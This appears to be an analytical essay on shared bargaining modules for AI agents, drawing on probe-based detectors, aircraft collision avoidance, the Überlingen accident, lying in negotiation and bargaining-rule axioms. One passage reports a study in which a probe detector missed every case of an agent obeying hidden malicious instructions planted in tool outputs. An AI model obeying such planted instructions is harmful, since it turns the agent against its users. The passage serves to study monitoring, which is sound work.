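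McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes as a first filter. A probe reuses activity that the model already produces, so it needs about a millionth of the compute of a language-model classifier. A false-alarm rate of 20 to 40 percent is tolerable in a first filter because each false alarm only leads to a more careful check. A bargaining trigger could work the same way, with a probe checking every message and a larger model checking the messages the probe flags.

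Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, returned to the high-stakes data and fixed each detector's cut-off before testing it. One detector used the words of the text, another used internal activity, and a third combined the two. Their AUROCs were similar, at 0.940, 0.945 and 0.957, but with cut-offs meant to keep false alarms below 5 percent, they caught 38, 50 and 64 percent of the high-stakes cases. With a 10 percent limit, the combined detector caught 74 percent. These cut-offs were strict. Gao had only 69 harmless cases from which to set them, and the combined detector's actual false-alarm rate under the 5 percent limit was 0.7 percent.

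Gao's statistics also show how much data a trigger would need. To be 95 percent confident that false alarms stay below a rate α, a developer needs at least

$$m = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. For a 5 percent limit this is 59. If the developer wants false alarms to be about as rare as the conflicts in the base-rate example, one in 100,000, the same formula gives roughly 300,000. Harmless cases are at least easy to collect. Real conflicts between powerful AI systems, which a developer would need in order to measure the detection rate, don't yet exist.

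The longer a negotiation runs, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a trigger checks after every message and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent over 10 messages and 64 percent over 20, assuming the errors are independent. A developer therefore has to limit the false-alarm rate for the whole negotiation. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes also work less well on long texts and many-turn conversations, and a difficult negotiation is likely to be both.

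A cut-off that works in one setting may fail in another. Gao also tested detectors on an agent that read hidden malicious instructions in the output of its tools. One detector had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once. Cut-offs meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced 18.7 to 20 percent. The experiment covered one kind of attack on one small model, so it doesn't show that such detectors generally fail. But neither Gao nor McKenzie and colleagues tested disputes between AI agents, and it would be optimistic to assume their detectors would do better there. An agent with surrogate goals also has to recognise threats against those goals, which is a narrower task. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses scenarios with and without threats for this task.

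### Aircraft collision avoidance as a working standard

Aviation already has a standardized trigger that overrides ordinary decisions in an emergency. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a device aboard airliners that works independently of air traffic control. The US Federal Aviation Administration describes it in a booklet on version 7.1. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, typically once a second when they are close, and divides the distance to each one by the closing speed to estimate the time until they meet. It makes a similar estimate for altitude. When both times are short enough, it issues a traffic advisory so that the crew can look out for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory with instructions for changing or limiting the climb or descent.

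The warning times depend on altitude.

| Altitude in feet | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

Two aircraft that are five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots will meet in 30 seconds. If they are also converging in altitude, their crews get a resolution advisory at 15,000 feet. At 8,000 feet they get only a traffic advisory at first, and the resolution advisory follows five seconds later. FAA slides presented at a 2024 international aviation meeting give the same range of 20 to 48 seconds for traffic advisories.

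Longer warning times protect more airspace but cause more unnecessary alerts. The FAA and the airlines turned down designs from the late 1960s and early 1970s because they would have caused so many false alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them. Time alone was also not enough, because when one aircraft slowly overtakes another, the two can get very close while the estimated time to closest approach stays long. TCAS therefore also alerts at a fixed minimum distance. A bargaining trigger could likewise add a limit on total losses to catch an agent that gives up an hour a week.

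If both aircraft have TCAS, the devices coordinate. The one that detects the threat first chooses a direction, say up, and sends a message restricting the other to down. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The FAA estimates from its safety studies that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it causes a few.

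On 1 July 2002 the system gave correct instructions and two aircraft still collided. A Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

- At 21:34:49 the air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev to descend.
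- At 21:34:56 TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing descended. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued.
- At 21:35:10 TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster, and they did.
- At 21:35:32 the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew knew that their instructions conflicted. In the cockpit transcript in the BFU's appendices, one of them says, "It says 'climb'", and another says of the controller, "He is guiding us down." Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing's crew gave TCAS priority. The investigators called the rules on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" and counted them among the causes. The controller didn't know what advisory either crew had received. The Boeing's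 crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, but the controller missed the message.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. Engineers also changed the software, and version 7.1 is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way. The accident is good evidence that developers who install the same bargaining module would also have to agree which instruction an agent should follow when the module and another authority disagree.

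The analogy does not extend to bargaining, because pilots do not compete over who climbs. Following an advisory usually takes an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude before it returns, and both crews badly want to avoid a collision, so an arbitrary number such as the aircraft's address can break a tie. If a higher address meant fewer cluster hours, companies would fight over addresses. TCAS also works mainly from measured distances and reported altitudes, which crews have no reason to falsify, whereas a company can gain by exaggerating its fallback. The success of TCAS therefore supports shared triggers and fixed priorities, but it is not evidence that rivals would accept a module that decides who gets what.

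### When only one side's trigger fires

Two agents with the same module can still clash if only one of them switches to it. In the cluster dispute, the outcome depends on which one switches. If only B's trigger fires, B's module proposes 55 hours for A and 45 for B, and A's learned model accepts because 55 is its minimum. If only A's trigger fires, A's module makes the same proposal, but B's learned model refuses anything below 50, so the agents reach no deal and lose the 70 hours. Torges warned about this clash between incompatible decision rules, and here it occurs even though the agents' developers had agreed on a rule.

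Imperfect detectors would often activate the module in only one agent. Suppose each agent's trigger catches 64 percent of conflicts, as Gao's combined detector did for high-stakes texts, and their errors are independent. Both triggers then fire in 41 percent of conflicts, neither fires in 13 percent, and exactly one fires in 46 percent, the most common outcome. Using the same detector in both agents would help, but they would still see different information.

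The obvious remedy is to make either side's alarm binding on both. In the example, the modules would then handle 87 percent of conflicts, but there would also be more false alarms. If each trigger has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, nearly 10 percent of harmless situations would go to the modules. By the cut-off formula, this is worthwhile whenever a missed conflict does far more harm than a needless handover. A binding alarm also gives each side the same power to call in the module as a right of request does, so a company could set its trigger to fire whenever the rule favours it. A standard would therefore have to specify the trigger's settings as well as the module's rule.

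Some opponents will have no module. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, can still advise a crew when the other aircraft has only an altitude-reporting transponder. It chooses a direction without coordination and changes its advice if the other aircraft's movements make that direction ineffective. A bargaining module could also act alone, but it would need a way to detect that the opponent had no module. If it offered every opponent an equal split of the gains and gave way whenever one held out for more, opponents would learn to hold out.

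### Who may override the module

The learned model must not be able to override the module. It is less clear whether people should be able to. Both *A2H* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* call for human approval before irreversible actions, and signing away 55 of the 100 cluster hours would often be irreversible. But if a manager at company B can reject the module's result, the manager will be tempted to do so whenever a better deal seems possible. Company A knows this, so it will treat the result as B's opening offer and hold back some concessions for later.

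But a module that nobody can stop is dangerous when its inputs are wrong. For example, if the learned model misread B's fallback as 1 hour instead of 10, the module would settle for too little.

Aviation uses a general rule with a short list of exceptions. The FAA tells crews to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can see the other aircraft and are sure they will stay clear of it. Warnings about wind shear and about hitting the ground take priority over TCAS alerts. TCAS issues no advisories to descend when the aircraft is already below about 1,100 feet. A crew that doesn't respond to an advisory becomes responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and it still must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

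A bargaining standard could copy that last restriction by letting a principal stop the module but not replace its proposal with a higher demand. B could still threaten to stop the module and forfeit everyone's gains unless A offered more. The standard would have to limit stops to faults that the other side can check, such as a wrong fallback figure, and require immediate notice to the other side that the module is off. Developers will presumably also insist on being able to shut down their own agents altogether, and no standard should try to prevent that. But the standard could treat a shutdown during talks as a failure to agree, so that neither company gains a second round of bargaining from it.

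Human approval works better before the trigger fires. A crew is expected to begin a TCAS manoeuvre within five seconds, which leaves no time to consult anyone, so the rules set the response in advance. Company B has until midnight, but it also benefits from deciding early, because before the talks begin its manager can check the fallback figure and set a reservation value without yet knowing which changes to the result would favour B.

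## Giving the module a description both sides accept

To select an agreement, a bargaining rule needs a description of the dispute: the available agreements, what each is worth to each party, and the disagreement point. Two agents can run identical modules and still fail to agree if their descriptions differ.

Suppose company A knows that its spare machines are worth 20 cluster hours, but company B thinks they are worth only 8. Each agent gives its own company's figures to its module. A's module starts from fallbacks of 20 and 10, splits the remaining 70 hours equally, and awards A 55 hours and B 45. B's module starts from 8 and 10, splits the remaining 82 hours equally, and awards A 49 and B 51. If each agent insists on its own module's result, their demands add up to 106 hours and the talks fail, although both modules applied the same formula correctly.

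B could ask A for the true figure, but A gains by overstating it, so B has reason to doubt the answer. Research on this problem is mostly proofs about simplified bargains, plus a toy simulation and a few experiments on language models.

### Private information and different starting beliefs

A's knowledge of its own machines is private information. Game theorists usually handle private information by assuming a common prior, meaning that the parties start from the same probabilities and differ only in what each has learned since. B would not know A's fallback, but both companies would have started with the same probability for each possible figure.

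AI agents from different developers may not share a prior. In 2020, Clifton showed how this can lead an agent to carry out a threat that nobody wanted carried out. A target cannot tell whether a threatener has bound itself to act. To use illustrative numbers, the target loses 30 if it gives in, and 100 if it refuses and the threatener acts. It should therefore give in if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 30 percent. The threatener believes that the target puts this chance at 50 percent, so it commits itself and expects the target to give in. The target actually puts it at 20 percent and refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. Had both known that they shared the same estimate, this would not have happened, because at 50 percent the target would have given in, and at 20 percent the threatener would have expected a refusal and made no commitment.

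Torges points out that the accidents of training that can give agents incompatible rules can also give them different priors. Installing the same module in both agents does not remove these differences if the module takes its probabilities from the learned models.

Clifton suggested that developers agree in advance on a measure of how well a probability fits the evidence. In a dispute, both agents would adopt whichever probability best fits the data they have both seen. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would be simpler, but the target would then understate its belief in the threat. The agreed measure avoids this because neither side reports anything, so it also cannot use what only one side knows.

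### Collaborative game specification

A year later, Clifton proposed a procedure that does use private models, called collaborative game specification. It has four steps.

1. Each agent reports its model of the dispute, which it may distort in its own favour.
2. Each agent compares the other's report with its own. If they are too far apart, it refuses to continue, and both agents do whatever they would have done without the procedure.
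3. If the reports are close enough, the agents combine them, for example by averaging the payoffs.
4. The agents apply an agreed bargaining rule to the combined model and carry out the result.

Clifton illustrated this with a simulation of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does. In the "noisy" version, each agent sees the payoffs with a random error, so the agents may disagree about which of them should swerve.

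By default, each agent picks the outcome with the higher total payoff in its own version of the game and plays its part in that outcome. Call the agents' errors ε₁ and ε₂. A positive error gives the higher total to the outcome where agent 1 drives on and agent 2 swerves, and a negative error gives it to the reverse. Agent 1 therefore drives on when ε₁ is positive, and agent 2 drives on when ε₂ is negative. Both conditions hold in a quarter of cases, and the agents collide. In another quarter, neither holds and both agents swerve.

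With the procedure, agent 1 reports ε₁ plus a distortion δ₁, and agent 2 reports ε₂ plus δ₂. They go ahead only if

$$|\epsilon_1+\delta_1-\epsilon_2-\delta_2| < 8\sigma$$

where σ sets the size of the noise. They then average the reports and play the outcome with the higher total. Clifton ran 1,000 replicates with σ = 0.5, which puts the limit at 4. The developers chose how much their agents would distort, from nothing up to σ, and Clifton looked for a pair of choices that neither developer would want to change. There was exactly one.

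Suppose ε₁ is 0.3 and ε₂ is −0.5. Without the procedure, both agents drive on and collide. With honest reports, the average is −0.1, so agent 1 swerves. But if agent 1 adds 0.5 to its report, the average becomes 0.15 and agent 2 has to swerve instead. The lie works because the reports are 1.3 apart, well inside the limit.

A limit of 1 would have stopped this lie, but it would also stop two honest agents from agreeing if their errors were 0.6 and −0.5. The agents exchange only unverifiable messages, so they can't tell an honest disagreement from a lie of the same size. To deter lying, an agent has to refuse some truthful reports, so even honest agents will sometimes fail to agree on a model.

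These refusals also happen where the procedure is most needed. The default policies already coordinate when both errors have the same sign. When reports are far apart, the errors usually have opposite signs, and without the procedure, opposite errors make the agents collide or both swerve.

Clifton chose 8σ "by fiddling around" and expected real training to find a better value. The limit is very loose. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, honest reports would exceed it about once in 65 million games. Even if both agents lied by the full σ in their own favour, they would exceed it only about once in 90,000 games. In that case, refusals can have done little to deter lying in the simulation, and the cap on how much an agent could distort kept the lies small. Equal lies in opposite directions also cancel out in the average, but they might not in a real dispute with more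 complicated models.

The procedure would be much harder to use in practice. A developer might have to extract an explicit model of the dispute from a trained network and then work out, perhaps in a simulator, which reports leave the agent better off. Clifton also assumed that agents face the same kinds of dispute after deployment as in training, an assumption he called extremely unrealistic.

Clifton had other worries. Agents may agree on a model in which fighting is still the rational choice, for instance because one side cannot promise not to attack later when it is stronger. They may also agree on a wrong model. For example, two nuclear powers that both underestimate the chance of a false alarm could put their weapons on sensitive triggers, believing this to be safe. Training an agent to write down a utility function and maximise it during negotiations might encourage it to do the same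 elsewhere, which AI safety researchers have long considered dangerous. A separate bargaining module would reduce this risk if the learned model could not use the module's parts for other work. Developers who never coordinate might also train their agents to use incompatible versions of the procedure.

### Lies about the task

In the 1990s, Rosenschein and Zlotkin classified a negotiating agent's possible lies by what the agent lies about. In their main example, two postmen collect letters from the same post office and may exchange letters before they set out. Each wants to walk as little as possible and must return to the office. They declare their letters, and a rule then picks the exchange that maximises the product of the distances they save.

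A *hidden* task is a real letter that a postman does not declare. Suppose the route is a loop eight units long. Postman 1 has one letter for a house near the office and one for a house on the far side. Postman 2 also has a letter for the far side. Each would walk eight units alone. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, so each expects to walk four. But if postman 1 hides the nearby letter, he appears to need to walk only six units. He would then never agree to walk the whole loop, so the only efficient exchange gives both declared letters to postman 2. Postman 1 then delivers only the hidden letter, walking two units instead of an expected four.

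Changing the form of the deal removes this advantage. Suppose a weighted lottery picks one postman to deliver all the declared letters. If postman 1 is picked with probability *p*, the declared savings are 6 − 8*p* for postman 1 and 8*p* for postman 2. Their product is largest when *p* is 3/8. Postman 1 then walks the whole loop with probability 3/8 and two units otherwise. That averages 4.25 units, more than the four units an honest declaration would have required.

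A *phantom* task is one that an agent claims to have but that does not exist. Both postmen have letters for a nearby house and a distant one, and postman 1 claims to have another letter for a house far beyond the nearby one. Sending postman 1 in that direction now looks sensible, so postman 2 gets the distant house. If a lottery assigns all the deliveries to one postman, the lie is risky because postman 2 may be chosen and ask for the letter that doesn't exist.

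A *decoy* task is a fake task that the liar can make real on demand. If postman 1 invents a letter and postman 2 asks for it, postman 1 can write an advertisement and hand it over, so a penalty for missing letters does not deter this lie.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) generalised these examples in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*. They obtained the following results for problems like the postmen's, in which doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately.

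| Lie | Fixed division of tasks | Lottery between divisions | Lottery for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden task | Can pay | Can pay | Never pays |
| Phantom task | Can pay | Does not pay if the penalty is high enough | Does not pay if the penalty is high enough |
| Decoy task | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |

An agent can often find a useful decoy without full information about the other's tasks. But *The case of the lying postman* (1993) showed that decoy letters never help the liar when the postmen use lotteries and the map is a tree, with no loops. More generally, none of the three lies helps under a lottery for the whole job if an extra task never adds more work for an agent that already has more to do. Sending faxes meets this condition when the only work is connecting to each destination.

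These results are unusually strong because engineers at a standards meeting can use them to determine exactly when to trust the reports. But the results depend on a narrow kind of dispute, in which everyone knows the cost of every task and the agents' goals don't conflict.

The cluster dispute is less forgiving. If the declared fallbacks are *a* and *b*, the module awards company A

$$\frac{100+a-b}{2}$$

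hours, so every hour that A adds to its declared fallback gains it half an hour. Claiming 40 instead of 20 raises A's award from 55 to 65. If the extra machines don't exist, this is a phantom. A could also rent some old machines for the week just to have them on its books, which would be a decoy. B has the same incentive. If A claims 60 and B claims 50, the module finds no split that beats both fallbacks, and the companies lose the 70 hours they could have shared.

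### A limit on every procedure

Changing the rule can make lying less profitable, but no rule solves the problem in general. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for the simplest possible deal. A seller owns one object, a buyer may want it, and each knows only what it is worth to themselves. Their possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. No procedure can then do all of the following:

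- lead to a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does;
- give both sides no reason to lie;
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part;
- run without money from outside.

The theorem also covers procedures that never ask anyone for a value, such as many rounds of haggling. For any such procedure in which both sides use their best strategies, a second procedure could ask each side for its value, work out the moves that side would have made and carry out the result. Neither side could gain by lying to the second procedure, because it could then also have gained by playing differently in the first, where it was already using its best strategy. Economists call this the revelation principle. A proof about procedures with honest reports therefore applies to every other procedure, including any module developers might write.

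How much this costs depends on the case. Suppose the seller's value *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied, known as a double auction, both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the average, and otherwise they don't trade. In one equilibrium, the prices are

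$$\text{seller: } \tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac{1}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{buyer: } \tfrac{2}{3}v+\tfrac{1}{12}$$

A seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both. Setting the buyer's price at or above the seller's and simplifying gives

$$v-c \ge \tfrac{1}{4}$$

so the two sides trade only when the object is worth at least a quarter more to the buyer.

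To find the average loss, let *d* be the difference *v* − *c*. For positive differences, its probability density is 1 − *d*. The gains from making every worthwhile trade, and the gains the double auction achieves, are

$$\int_0^1 d(1-d)\,dd=\tfrac{1}{6} \qquad\qquad \int_{1/4}^1 d(1-d)\,dd=\tfrac{9}{64}$$

The double auction therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure does better in this example without outside money. Making every worthwhile trade happen would take a subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the total expected gains from those trades.

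The two sides miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but they still get 84 percent of the possible gains because the trades they miss are the small ones. A developer who mainly wants to avoid breakdowns would care more about the 44 percent figure.

The theorem assumes that every value in each range is possible, and its result may not hold otherwise. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Deals over several goods can also behave differently. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) finds that it can cost less to keep a seller in the deal when one party owns two different goods that partly replace each other. The difficulty is greater if each party owns one of the goods, unless the goods are worth more together.

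For bargaining modules, the most useful limit of the theorem is that it applies only when the two sides' values overlap. If both sides know that any reasonable deal beats no deal, a fixed settlement works without either side reporting anything. In the cluster dispute, if everyone knows that A's fallback is at most 30 hours and B's at most 20, both companies always gain from a fixed split of 55 and 45, and neither can change it by lying. The worst conflicts between AI systems may be like this, since a sufficiently destructive war leaves everyone worse off than almost any settlement. But a fixed split ignores the facts of the case, so the parties would have to agree on it beforehand. The theorem also applies again as soon as one side might believe that it can win without losing much.

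### Proving the facts

Everything so far assumes that the parties can make claims but cannot prove them. If company A can prove its fallback, for instance by letting B's agent run a test program on its spare machines, it no longer gains from giving a false figure. Proof works better for machines and contracts than for preferences, because no similar test would show how much a company wants the hours.

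Being able to prove facts can also hurt the party that holds them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system wants to help a defender and can publicly prove whether the defender is strong or weak. It reveals strength whenever it can, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker therefore reads silence as weakness, and the defender can end up worse off on average than with no AI system at all. A binding promise to always stay silent would avoid this. A bargaining standard could make such a promise binding by fixing in advance which facts both sides must prove and which they must not.

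An agent can also reveal its information only to agents that will do the same. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2023 that such arrangements can sustain efficient outcomes despite private information. But the agents have to inspect each other's source code, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that this may be impractical. Companies with a shared module would at least have some code to show each other.

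### Computing on secrets

A company may be willing to prove its fallback to a module but not to its rival because, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains, nobody can credibly promise not to exploit information after seeing it.

Inventors must describe an idea to sell it, but they risk having the buyer take it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical solution. Both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to see into. The inventor's agent reveals the invention there, and the buyer's agent examines it. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything.

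Such hardware is not perfectly secure, so the researchers split the secret among several providers and work out how valuable a secret this can protect. Suppose *k* providers must collude to steal a secret worth ω, each breach has a probability *p* of detection, and a colluding provider pays a penalty *C* if anyone detects the theft. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

$$\omega \le \frac{k\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

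With three providers, a 20 percent chance of detecting each breach and a penalty of 1 million dollars, this protects a secret worth up to about 2.9 million dollars. A secret whose loss could decide a conflict between states would need far larger penalties or many more providers.

The hardware keeps data secret but does not check whether it is true. The buyer's agent can test an invention, but a module inside the same hardware would accept a false fallback figure as readily as one outside it. Stephenson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both agents know what fraction of the invention's value the inventor could earn alone. The equivalent assumption in the cluster dispute would be that B already knew A's fallback. To be useful there, the hardware would also need direct access to evidence such as A's machine records.

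The result can also reveal secrets, even if the data is deleted afterwards. If B knows its own fallback is 10 and receives 45 hours, it can work backwards through the formula to find that A's fallback is 20.

Learned agents may not make good use of such protection even when it works. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, gave ten language models the inventor's side of such a negotiation and had one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, score how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told they had no protected hardware and 0.45 when they were told they did. A certificate confirming the protection raised the average only to 0.47, and a failed certificate lowered it to 0.09. Seven models revealed more after a valid certificate and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 71 percent. None of the 2,000 runs used real protected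 hardware, and how much a model reveals is an indirect measure of whether it treats sharing as safe. Bottazzi and Park also report that language models playing Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate confidentially.

This is a reason to let the module decide what to disclose as well as what to agree to. A written rule that releases the fallback figure after receiving a valid certificate of what code is running would work the same way every time.

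### Checking afterwards

Companies could also accept each other's figures during the talks and let an auditor check them later. In the cluster dispute, A gains ten hours by claiming 40 instead of 20. If an auditor checks one deal in ten and A keeps the hours either way, the lie is unprofitable only if the fine exceeds the value of 100 hours, the whole week's supply. Checking every deal would lower that threshold to the value of ten hours but cost more.

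Stephenson and colleagues doubt that enforcement after the fact works well for inventions, because the victim has to detect the misuse, prove it and win in court. A false fallback is easier to check, since the auditor knows which figure to look at. But an auditor may not be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake, and heavy fines for honest mistakes would make companies reluctant to use the module.

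Companies that deal with each other regularly can deter lying more easily, through reputation. *Lying in negotiations*, a LessWrong post, finds no principled way to rule out lies about what a party wants, but notes that people who too often exploit others' ignorance meet growing scepticism and lose their reputation. This helps with weekly disputes over computing time, but much less in a single conflict so destructive that the loser can neither collect a fine nor refuse to deal with the liar again.

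## The rule that selects an agreement

Once both modules have the same description of a dispute, selecting an agreement is a calculation. In the cluster dispute, most well-known rules give 55 hours to company A and 45 to company B, because the companies can divide the hours in any proportion and every hour one gives up goes to the other. Many disputes offer only a few possible agreements, and the rules select different ones. Two agents that follow different rules can then end up with nothing. What each rule does can be proved mathematically, but the evidence on what happens when agents follow different rules comes from small simulated games.

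### Four rules and one game

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be what the two parties get from an agreement, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ what they get if talks fail. Party $i$'s gain from the agreement is $u_i - d_i$.

- The *utilitarian* rule picks the agreement with the largest total, $u_1+u_2$.
- The *egalitarian* rule makes the smaller gain, $\min(u_1-d_1,\,u_2-d_2)$, as large as possible.
- The *Nash* rule maximises the product of the gains, $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$.
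- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the best payoffs each could get without leaving the other worse off than no deal, it picks the Pareto-optimal agreement where

$$\frac{u_1-d_1}{m_1-d_1}=\frac{u_2-d_2}{m_2-d_2}$$

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky in which different rules can select different agreements. If both players choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0,0).

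The players can also let a lottery decide. If it picks Bach with probability *p*, their average payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of Bach | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The total is 4 + *p*, largest at *p* = 1 | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff is 2 − *p*, largest at *p* = 0 | 0 | (2, 2) |
| Nash | The product is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², largest at *p* = ½ | ½ | (3, 1.5) |
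| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (2 + 2*p*)/4 equals (2 − *p*)/2 at *p* = ½ | ½ | (3, 1.5) |

The even lottery requires a coin toss that both agents can observe and neither can rig. Without one, the Nash rule cannot separate the two concerts, because the product of the players' gains is 4 for both. Stastny and colleagues write the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as a comparison between the ratio of the players' gains and a target ratio. Neither concert matches the target exactly, and which one is closer depends on the direction of division. Dividing player 1's gain by player 2's gives 4 for Bach and 1 for Stravinsky, against a target of 2, so Stravinsky is closer. Dividing the other way gives 0.25 and 1, against a target of 0.5, so Bach is closer. Two developers could both program "the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule" and still send their agents to different concerts, so a standard would have to settle such details as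 well as name the rule.

If the players could pay each other, the rules would mostly agree. The players would choose Bach, which produces a total of 5, and the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would all split that total evenly. The utilitarian rule would accept any split. Payments may not be possible when the dispute is over something like control of a territory.

### What each rule gives up

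Theorists compare bargaining rules by the conditions, or axioms, they satisfy. All four rules are *impartial*, meaning that swapping the players' names only swaps their payoffs. They differ on three other conditions, which one can test by making small changes to the game.

Suppose first that player 2's developer measures payoffs in units a tenth the size, so that player 2's 1 and 2 become 10 and 20. The utilitarian rule now selects Stravinsky, with a total of 22 against 14 for Bach. The egalitarian rule now selects Bach, where the smaller payoff is 4, compared with 2 for Stravinsky. Both rules have reversed their choice, although only the units have changed. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select the even lottery.

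Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this to two views of what the payoff numbers mean. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules treat each party's payoffs as a private scale, while the utilitarian and egalitarian rules treat them as comparable amounts, such as willingness to pay. Comparing payoffs is reasonable for a module that divides computing hours or money. But if the payoffs are scores from inside a trained network, one agent's 10 has no known relation to another's, and a rule that depends on units would reward whichever developer chose the more favourable scale.

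The two rules respond differently when an option that nobody chose is removed. If a regulation caps player 1's average payoff at 3, the even lottery is still available, so the Nash rule still picks it, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to about (2.57, 1.71) because the most player 1 could gain has fallen from 4 to 3. A company could exploit the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule by inventing an extravagant option to raise its own maximum.

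Finally, suppose Bach improves for player 2, paying (4, 1.4) instead of (4, 1). This improvement makes the Nash rule switch from the lottery to Bach outright, which lowers player 2's payoff from 1.5 to 1.4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead raises player 2's payoff from 1.5 to 1.625. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that their rule is the only one that satisfies a set of four axioms, which replaces Nash's independence condition with a form of *monotonicity*, the requirement that better options hurt nobody. Their guarantee covers only changes that leave both sides' best possible payoffs the same. If Bach improved from (4, 1) to (6, 1), their rule would cut player 2's payoff from 1.5 to about 1.43.

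The egalitarian rule, which *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines as strictly equal gains, can be wasteful. If (4, 1) were the only possible agreement, equal gains would require player 1 to throw away 3. Stastny and colleagues avoid this waste by allowing only Pareto-optimal outcomes, so their version would select (4, 1). But if (2, 2) also became available, their version would switch to it, leaving player 1 with 2 instead of 4.

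| Condition | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | Yes | Only if it allows unequal gains | Yes | Yes |
| Impartial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by units | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by removing unchosen options | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better options hurt nobody | No | Only with strictly equal gains | No | Only if best payoffs stay the same |

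The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point. If player 2 could get 1.5 elsewhere, the rule would still pick (4, 1), and player 2 would reject the agreement. A module that used this rule would first have to discard every agreement that leaves someone worse off than no deal.

None of this shows which rule is best, and developers may disagree about which one to standardize. But for preventing breakdowns, choosing the same rule matters more than which rule they choose.

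### When agents follow different rules

Suppose player 1's agent follows the utilitarian rule and player 2's agent follows the egalitarian rule. Player 1's agent chooses Bach and player 2's agent chooses Stravinsky, so they get (0,0). Selfishness is not the cause, because they still get (0,0) if they swap rules and each tries to bring about the outcome that the other side prefers. An agent that uses the Nash rule and follows the coin flip would match a utilitarian partner only half the time, for an average payoff of (2, 0.5).

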